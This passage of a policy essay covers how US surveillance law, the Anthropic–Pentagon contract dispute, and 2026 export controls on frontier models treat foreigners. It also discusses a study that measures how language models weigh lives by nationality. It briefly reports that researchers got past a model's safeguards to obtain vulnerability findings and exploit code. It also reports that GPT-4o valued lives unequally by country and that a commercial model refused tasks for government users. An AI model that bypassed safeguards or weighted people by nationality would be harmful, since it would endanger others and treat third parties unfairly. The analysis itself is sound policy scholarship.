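In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant. In 2008 Congress built on the distinction between Americans and foreigners abroad when it added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of non-Americans abroad. A special court reviews the general rules, but no judge approves the individual targets, of whom there were about 290,000 in 2024. Agencies can target people who are not suspects if they expect to learn something useful about foreign affairs or security.

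Agencies may not use Section 702 to target anyone inside the United States or any "US person", a term that mainly covers citizens and permanent residents. They can therefore target the nurse in Malawi. They cannot target the Indian engineer while he is in California, but they could if he visited his parents in India, since a work visa does not make him a US person.

Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, gives foreigners some safeguards. Agencies may intercept communications only as far as is necessary and proportionate for a recognized purpose, whatever the nationality of the people affected. They may not spy to suppress dissent or to help American companies beat foreign competitors. People from approved countries can also complain to an intelligence official and then to a special review court, which can order an agency to delete data.

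The approved countries include the EU's members, Britain and Switzerland, but not Malawi. The EU's highest court had twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance, and American companies needed a new arrangement that would survive. The United States therefore granted the right to complain largely to get something in return, *R* in the earlier inequality, and Malawi had no comparable trade to offer. A later president can also withdraw the order without asking Congress.

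These rules date from a time when analysts could read only a small part of what agencies collected. A model can read nearly all of it, so the same legal permission now allows much closer surveillance. Anthropic made a similar argument in its dispute with the Pentagon, but only about Americans.

### From a contract to a blacklist

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. That July the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis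 of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

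Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explaining that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine such scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons on the narrower ground that current models were not reliable enough. He added that such weapons might one day be critical to American defence, so this protection for people abroad might have lasted only until the models improved.

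On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. His department issued the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, described Anthropic as a hostile party. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

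OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. According to the parts OpenAI published, the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. The department could loosen that limit by changing its policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses data the government buys. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Until an agency signed one, that condition may have protected foreigners more than any of the surveillance clauses.

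### Whom the surveillance limits protected

The texts in the table all limit surveillance, but they name different groups. The last three columns give my reading of the wording, which no court has tested.

| Text | Who it names | Permanent resident | Visa holder in the US | Person abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's usage policy for the department | "Americans" | Probably covered | Unclear | Not covered |
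| Amodei's statement | Targets of "mass domestic surveillance" | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI's amended contract | US persons and nationals | Covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless a US citizen or permanent resident |
| Presidential directive of June 2026 | "American citizens", plus general constitutional rights | Through the Constitution | Through the Constitution | Not covered, unless a US citizen |

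(The last column also understates the protection that the first text gives an American living abroad.) None of these texts would have stopped the department from using AI to monitor most of a foreign country's population for an intelligence purpose that American law allowed. Amodei wrote, "We support the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions."

We should not conclude that Anthropic thought foreigners' privacy worthless. A ban on surveillance abroad would have ruled out much of what intelligence agencies do, and the company would very likely have lost its contracts. A government can also use what it learns about its own people to arrest opponents and stay in power, whereas it usually cannot arrest people in another country. That is a good reason to worry more about domestic surveillance, but it does little to justify having no limit on surveillance abroad,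 especially since American intelligence can lead to a missile strike or be shared with a friendly government that does arrest its opponents.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the statute before her, which covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not apply to a company that openly insisted on its contract terms. Her ruling left the department free to buy AI from another supplier.

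The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second statute covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and that the majority counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation, even without a bad motive.

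The two courts also saw the facts differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, see the department's prompts, or change a model once the department had it. The appeals court's majority thought the company could enforce its restrictions through training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for government users. The refusals described in Lin's ruling involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. They are weak evidence that a military version would fail in battle, but the majority was right that a developer can build refusals into a model before delivering it.

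Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

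If the September ruling stands, it matters for foreigners, although neither case was about them. By the majority's reasoning, training government models to refuse indiscriminate surveillance of people anywhere would also be manipulation, and the department could exclude a developer for it.

### The directive of 5 June

While the cases were in progress, the administration made its position general policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system on which American forces depend. Officials must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. Breaking Defense noted that such an exception could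 cover Anthropic's Mythos, which the NSA was using.

The directive says AI can make military operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians, many of whom would be foreigners. But its section on accountability mentions only constitutional protections, civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the directive "pays lip service" to these rights. The directive does not withdraw the 2022 order on interception, so foreigners formally keep that order's safeguards.

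The directive withdrew Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the accompanying guidance, which had barred national security agencies from letting AI make the final decision on a person's asylum claim or entry to the United States. That ban was one of the few American rules on AI that mainly protected foreigners. The directive also required Hegseth to rewrite his department's policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. OpenAI's published limit on such weapons depends partly on that policy.

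The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* separates two issues in the Anthropic dispute: who controls a system once the military has it, and what the military may lawfully do with it. The memo settles the first in the government's favour. It mostly leaves the second to existing law, which gives people abroad very little protection.

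### Should elected officials set the limits?

The administration argues that a company should not decide how a democracy defends itself. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The Pentagon's spokesman had also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the administration, also argues that commanders cannot plan around a tool if its supplier keeps control over lawful uses of it.

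I think the democratic part of this argument is strong. Today's supplier may have sensible scruples, but another might refuse to help defend an ally, or sell its veto to whoever pays most. The practical part is weaker in this case, because Anthropic said that the military made operational decisions and that the company could not switch off a model in use. The argument is also a better reason to choose another supplier than to punish the first one.

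Some of the government's opponents do not want companies to decide either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, says in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress should protect privacy by statute, because otherwise Americans' privacy depends on private talks between a company and a few military officials.

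For people abroad, all these answers have the same defect, because they rely on institutions accountable to American voters. A company also has foreign customers to lose, and some of its staff and shareholders are foreigners. This could make suppliers a little more considerate of people abroad than governments are, but Anthropic's red lines, drawn at great cost to the company, did not cover most of those people. Suppliers also compete, so if one had insisted on protecting foreigners, Hegseth could have given the same reply, that other suppliers had never raised the matter.

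### What models do unless told otherwise

Officials will often leave nationality out of their instructions, so a model's own tendencies matter too. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested these tendencies by making 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. Each question asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because order can affect the answer, and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

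They then fitted scores, called utilities, that would best explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ).

Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by exactly the denominator, it picks the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. Such scores predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

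To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, *N*, and the country, and found that the utilities usually fitted a curve:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*.

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their utilities are equal. If *a* is the same for both, one life in the first country is worth e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) lives in the second.

By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which implies a welfare weight of about 10 on a Japanese person relative to an American. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China well above those in the United States. The US aid budget implied a weight far below 1 for people in poor countries, so the model's apparent bias was in the opposite direction. GPT-4o might answer that it has no such preference if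 someone asked it directly. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data gives large models similar values, but they did not show where this ranking came from.

### How far to trust the exchange rates

The formula can produce a ratio of ten from a weak preference because it divides the difference *b*₁ − *b*₂ by *a*, which measures how much the model responds to the number of lives. If *a* is 1, a difference of 0.23 makes one life worth about 1.26 lives elsewhere. If *a* is 0.1, the same difference makes it worth about ten. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore appear to value nationalities very differently when its preference between them is slight.

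The forced choice may also create part of the leaning. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how unstable such tests are and found in 2025 that models often chose a neutral answer when they could. Someone who values a Pakistani and an American life equally but must pick one may choose because of some minor association. The questions are also worded as choices between states of the world, so a model might consider what an outcome implies about poverty or war instead of weighing the lives alone.

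*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that the context in which a company deploys a model changes how the model ranks countries. The study also repeats Mazeika's experiment on a smaller scale, with 50 outcomes, to test whether utilities and exchange rates stay stable across contexts. In *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025), older models, including GPT-4, rated countries for university applications, travel and relocation. They often favoured countries where people spoke the language of the prompt, so a ministry that uses a model in its own language might unintentionally bias it towards its own country.

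For these reasons, the ratio of ten is a poor guide to what a model would do at a border or in an aid office. Even in Mazeika's open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with their highest measured utility only a little more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may rank countries differently. The experiment does show that we can't assume a model will treat people equally when nobody asks it to.

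Mazeika and colleagues propose to correct bad preferences by retraining models to match the judgments of a citizens' assembly. They tested this with a simulated assembly whose members were based on US census profiles, and the retraining reduced political bias. But a government that used this method to decide how much foreigners count would consult only its own residents. The retraining could then make a model less generous to people abroad, even if it became less biased by the assembly's standard.

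### What developers' rules say about third parties

The two best-known sets of rules for AI models both say that models should consider people other than those instructing them. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should keep caring about the wellbeing of these people while acting for its principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should also weigh values such as privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, neither of which depends on citizenship.

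OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. It aims to prevent serious harm to "users or others". The late 2025 version says OpenAI's models should never help with certain grave harms, including persecution and mass surveillance.

If these rules applied to the Pentagon's models, they would protect foreigners better than any clause in the Pentagon contracts. Anthropic's constitution exempts some specialized models, presumably including Claude Gov. OpenAI presented its ban on grave harms as applying to every deployment, but the surveillance clause in its contract covers only US persons, and the department may use the models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI could argue that lawful foreign intelligence is not mass surveillance, but the public cannot see how its models for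 classified work apply that distinction.

Neither document instructs a model to give foreigners the same weight as citizens. Such an instruction would be odd, because a legitimate government may put its own people first and models are supposed to follow reasonable instructions even when no reason is given. The rules are meant to stop a model from helping to persecute a foreign minority, but they probably would not prevent it from applying an ordinary visa policy that gives applicants very little weight.

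### One border-screening task, two instructions

In a hypothetical example, a consulate uses a model to screen 100,000 visa applications. The model accurately estimates each applicant's chance of seriously breaking the terms of the visa. The chance is 60% for 1,000 applicants, 5% for 20,000, and practically zero for the rest.

The first instruction is to recommend refusing a visa only when a serious breach is more likely than not. The second is to recommend refusal whenever there is real doubt, because nobody has a right to a visa.

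| | First instruction | Second instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants refused | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Rule-breakers kept out | 600 | 1,600 |
| People refused who would have kept the rules | 400 | 19,400 |

The second instruction keeps out 1,000 more rule-breakers but also turns away 19,000 more people who would have done nothing wrong. An agency that prefers it treats a wrongful refusal as less than 1/19 as bad as a serious breach. That may be fair if the breach is a terrorist attack, but much less so if it is a few months of unauthorized work.

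The model's estimates are the same in both cases, and neither instruction mentions nationality. The consular officer is the model's user, while the applicant is a third party. American courts rarely review a consulate's refusal, so most of the 19,400 would have no one to appeal to.

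## US limits on foreigners' access to frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

American officials who limit foreigners' access to AI have usually sorted people by country instead of considering them one at a time, as a consular officer does with visa applicants. In June 2026, they barred all foreigners worldwide from two models for 18 days. This is the closest example of how a government treats foreigners when it controls a frontier model. The methods came from earlier controls on chips.

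### The chip caps of January 2025

The United States had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Each country in the middle tier could import up to roughly 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027, or more if it reached an agreement with the US government or its companies earned a special status. Elon Musk's company xAI already had about twice that many in a single data centre in Memphis.

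The cap would hardly have affected poor countries. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year needed no licence and did not count towards a country's total, and that was far more than a Malawian university could afford. The cap mattered to countries with the money for large data centres, including some close US allies. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the eighteen allies in the top tier. Poland and Portugal were not, so they faced a cap although both belong to NATO. The rule also added a control on the weights of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), so the idea of treating a model as a controlled export predates the Trump administration's use of it.

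On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that governments in the lower tiers had objected, as had the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which argued that the caps would send customers to China. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told senators that the rule had given 120 nations reason to think they "couldn't necessarily count on us". *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, lists the department's own reasons: the burden on industry, the harm to innovation, and friction with partners relegated to "second-tier" status. These reasons all concern American interests, but the decision also benefited foreigners by sparing more than 100 countries a cap.

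### Two models called Mythos

Models came under similar control a year later. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a few dozen companies and agencies through a programme called Project Glasswing. (The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls this model Mythos 5, which is the name of a later model.) At this stage Anthropic chose the partners itself.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up the voluntary government review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber skills. Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before release to the "trusted partners", and there is no set date for public release.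 Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before general release. Officials must also help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals and community banks to get defensive AI tools. The order does not mention foreign governments.

Anthropic launched two more models on 9 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

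### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Citizens of allied countries were not exempt (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

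The department used an "is informed" letter. Export controls mostly work through published lists of goods and destinations, which take months to change. An "is informed" letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control office, tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular product, effective immediately. BIS had previously sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the department's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter formally required a licence and was not a ban, but a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot apply for a licence for each foreign user.

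According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies essential to national security, and on section 744.22, a regulation that normally concerns products that could help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. To apply this regulation to a nurse in Malawi, officials presumably had to assume that any foreign user might pass on the model's output.

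It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when a person abroad, or a foreigner in the United States, sends its model a prompt and gets a reply, a question raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The model's weights never leave the company's servers. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The government's best argument is that the reply may contain controlled knowledge, such as working code for an attack. Export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* explains that, by the same logic, access to a model would be comparable to receiving technical secrets.

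### Was the danger real?

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also argued that no company can make a model impossible to trick, so withdrawing a model whenever somebody found a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical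 evidence. It did not object in either of its statements to restricting access by nationality.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, but it says the letter contained no details that might rebut them. If the findings are right, the order did little for security, because a foreign attacker could have used Kimi instead. A better argument for the order is that only safeguards stop the public from using Mythos 5 to find and exploit vulnerabilities, which Anthropic itself says the model can do better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who learned of one bypass on a Friday could not know how much further someone might take it.

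This is a good reason to suspend a model for a few days, but not to suspend it only for foreigners, since American criminals can attack hospitals too. American police can arrest Americans more easily, and foreign intelligence services are dangerous in ways that most criminals are not, but these differences do not explain why Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers lost access. A simpler explanation is that officials used the law they had. Export law lets the Commerce Department control what foreigners receive, and no comparable statute lets it take a chatbot away from Americans.

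### The people the order covered

Export law normally treats permanent residents like citizens. If the letter followed that practice, an Indian engineer on a work visa lost the right to use Fable 5, but an Indian colleague with a green card did not. In practice neither could use it, because Anthropic had switched it off.

Legion LegalTech sued the government over the order on 23 June, in Washington. The company is based in San Jose, makes software that drafts documents for lawyers, and employs Canadians who work from Canada. It alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls a week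 later, which removed most of the reason for an urgent ruling. The Canadians' interests reached a court because an American company employed them. The nurse, or a Canadian firm with no American presence, would have had much more trouble getting a hearing.

Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. Chatham House adds that the restrictions also covered AI safety institutes outside the United States, which are government bodies that test models for dangerous abilities. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Officials justified the order by citing a flaw in those safeguards, but the order excluded some of the people best qualified to find further flaws. Foreign teams that defend banks and power grids also lost access, although an attack on a foreign bank can spread to American banks.

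Allies had no more protection from this order than Britain had from the McMahon Act of 1946. But the order lasted less than three weeks, while the McMahon Act took twelve years to relax.

### How access came back

The table shows who could use each model, according to Anthropic's statements.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic's customers worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
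| 12 June, under the order | No foreign nationals | No foreign nationals |
| 12 June, in practice | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected US organizations |
| 1 July | Anthropic's customers worldwide | Selected US organizations, with talks about adding others |

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex to a second letter. The letter's wording, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also covered those organizations' foreign employees. Access now depended on a user's employer instead of nationality. The Indian engineer could use Mythos 5 if his employer was on the list, even though Americans at unlisted companies could not.

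Four days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had by then trained an extra filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. The company had also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, share its threat reports with the government before publishing them, set up teams to work on government priorities, and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In the terms used earlier, he meant alignment with a principal, and that principal was the United States rather than humanity.

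The reversal was complete only for Fable 5. From 30 June, giving Mythos 5 to a foreigner no longer required a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which covered foreigners in the United States and abroad. Yet Anthropic announced the same day that it was still coordinating with the government about access for partners in other countries, as if it still needed permission.

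OpenAI also restricted access to a new model, although it had not received a letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the group as a small set of American companies. The administration approved a wider release in early July.

### Partner lists and a framework nobody can read

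In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for their lists of partners, through a new programme called Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports both this claim and the White House's denial, in which an official said that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

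Both accounts could be literally true, since the June order gave companies reason to ask before they act. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order worked as an implicit threat to every developer. The Center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion in June. Most of the Center's examples of possible abuse concern Americans, such as a president giving one political party a new model before an election and denying it to the other.

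At the beginning of August, officials finished the framework that the executive order called for and decided not to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public does not know which models it covers, where the thresholds lie, or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a partner, and that allies outside the process would have to guess. In September, companies still had questions about who would get access. In mid-October, Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

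For foreigners, the secrecy may be worse than the 2025 caps. Under the Diffusion Rule, the US treated Poland as less trustworthy than Germany, but the rule was published, so Polish officials could see where their country stood and complain, and their complaints helped to end the policy. Today, a foreign health ministry that wants early access to an American model cannot find out whether it is eligible or how to qualify. Some of the secrecy is justified because publishing the cyber tests could help developers or attackers get round them, but an attacker would seem to gain little from learning which countries may apply.

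Some of the secrecy could also lead to a shared arrangement. At the G7 summit in France in June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. A British bank would probably benefit from the scheme, but Malawi is unlikely to be among the first partners.

### The chip rule of November 2026

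In mid-November BIS released the next public rule, which again concerned chips. It covered remote access and was due to take effect on the 19th. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had suddenly become leading importers as a result.

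Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The same limit applies to companies from very poor countries on the embargo list, such as Haiti and South Sudan, although few would want to rent that much.

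Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. BIS says these countries present a higher risk that chips will reach forbidden users. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this requirement does not apply if the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends monthly reports. An American company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, but a Malaysian company cannot. American firms may be easier for BIS to supervise, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors.

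Another exemption lets data centres provide unlimited computing to restricted companies that use it only to rank or recommend products and content. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent any number of chips abroad to recommend products, but the data centre's supplier would need a licence for a Chinese hospital group to rent the same number to run a diagnostic model. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to slow Chinese development of advanced AI, but it isn't based on which uses help people most.

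The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after officials promised not to enforce it. The new policy is less restrictive for most of the world, because it names five countries, while the Diffusion Rule would have capped well over a hundred. But BIS may add countries to the list, and the computing threshold is less than half the order size that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed without a licence.

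The legal basis is again uncertain. The bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The bill has not become law. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

### Three readings of June

The June order may mean that officials feared misuse, that they wanted bargaining power, or that they did not much care what happened to foreigners. Some evidence supports each interpretation.

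Fear of misuse explains the timing best. Officials acted after a specific report, applied the order only to the two models that shared the risky abilities, and lifted it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But fear of misuse does not explain why no ally was exempt, and it is hard to square with Anthropic's evidence that much weaker models could do the same things.

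The main evidence that the June ban was meant to give the government bargaining power over Anthropic is what the company gave up. Anthropic was already fighting the Department of War in court, and by the end of the two weeks it had promised the government staff and computing power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that it is hard to tell whether the decision was about safety or was an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. But Anthropic says it had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, so some of the promises were probably not new. There is also little sign that officials used the ban to get anything from foreign governments. If the aim was bargaining power over Anthropic, foreigners lost access because of a dispute between the company and its own government.

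The reading most relevant here is indifference, and the decision of 26 June is better evidence for it than the order of 12 June. The earlier order also hurt Americans, and people who think they are facing an emergency act crudely. By 26 June, officials had had two weeks to study the problem, and they could have put any organization in the world on the list for Mythos 5. According to Chatham House, every organization on the list was American. The EU's cyber defenders and Britain's safety institute could have used the model for the same work as the listed companies, and their governments had strong reasons to keep it secure.

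Under the earlier inequality, a government that left these allies out must have seen a large risk *C* in sharing with them, expected little return *R*, or given their citizens a low welfare weight *w*. A large *C* is hard to believe, because the list admitted foreign employees of American companies, and an employee is at least as likely to leak something as an allied security agency. Officials may have started with the organizations they knew and meant to add others. Still, the best explanation for both dates is probably that officials genuinely feared misuse and gave little thought to foreigners' losses. This doesn't mean they gave foreigners no weight, and nobody can measure *w* from such a short episode when the government has published so little of its reasoning.

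### Why the ban was short

The official explanation for the reversal is that Anthropic fixed the safeguards and made its commitments. Other pressures also favoured a reversal, and outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

American customers had lost the model too, and on 18 June members of the House from both parties wrote to Lutnick to demand the legal justification for the ban, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026). Competition with China was another pressure. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned on the day the ban ended that such limits could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote of the American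 restrictions, "This is how you lose the AI race."

Allied governments had a chance to complain at the G7 summit, five days into the ban. Any complaints they made had little effect at first, since the list of 26 June did not include those governments.

Most of these pressures came from Americans who had something to lose. Closing USAID hurt mainly people abroad, and most of the cuts lasted, although aid also costs far more to restore than access to a model. The order on Fable 5 inconvenienced many Americans, and officials withdrew it in 18 days. Foreigners got the model back because the company could not separate them from its American customers, and because both the company and the government wanted the world to keep buying American AI.

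The first of these protections may not last. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with orders of this kind. Once companies can check nationality, officials can cut off foreigners without Americans noticing. A company would still have a reason to object, because it would lose revenue from foreign customers, but a clinic in Malawi that pays little or nothing would add little to that revenue.

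## Plans for national and international AI projects, 2024 to 2026

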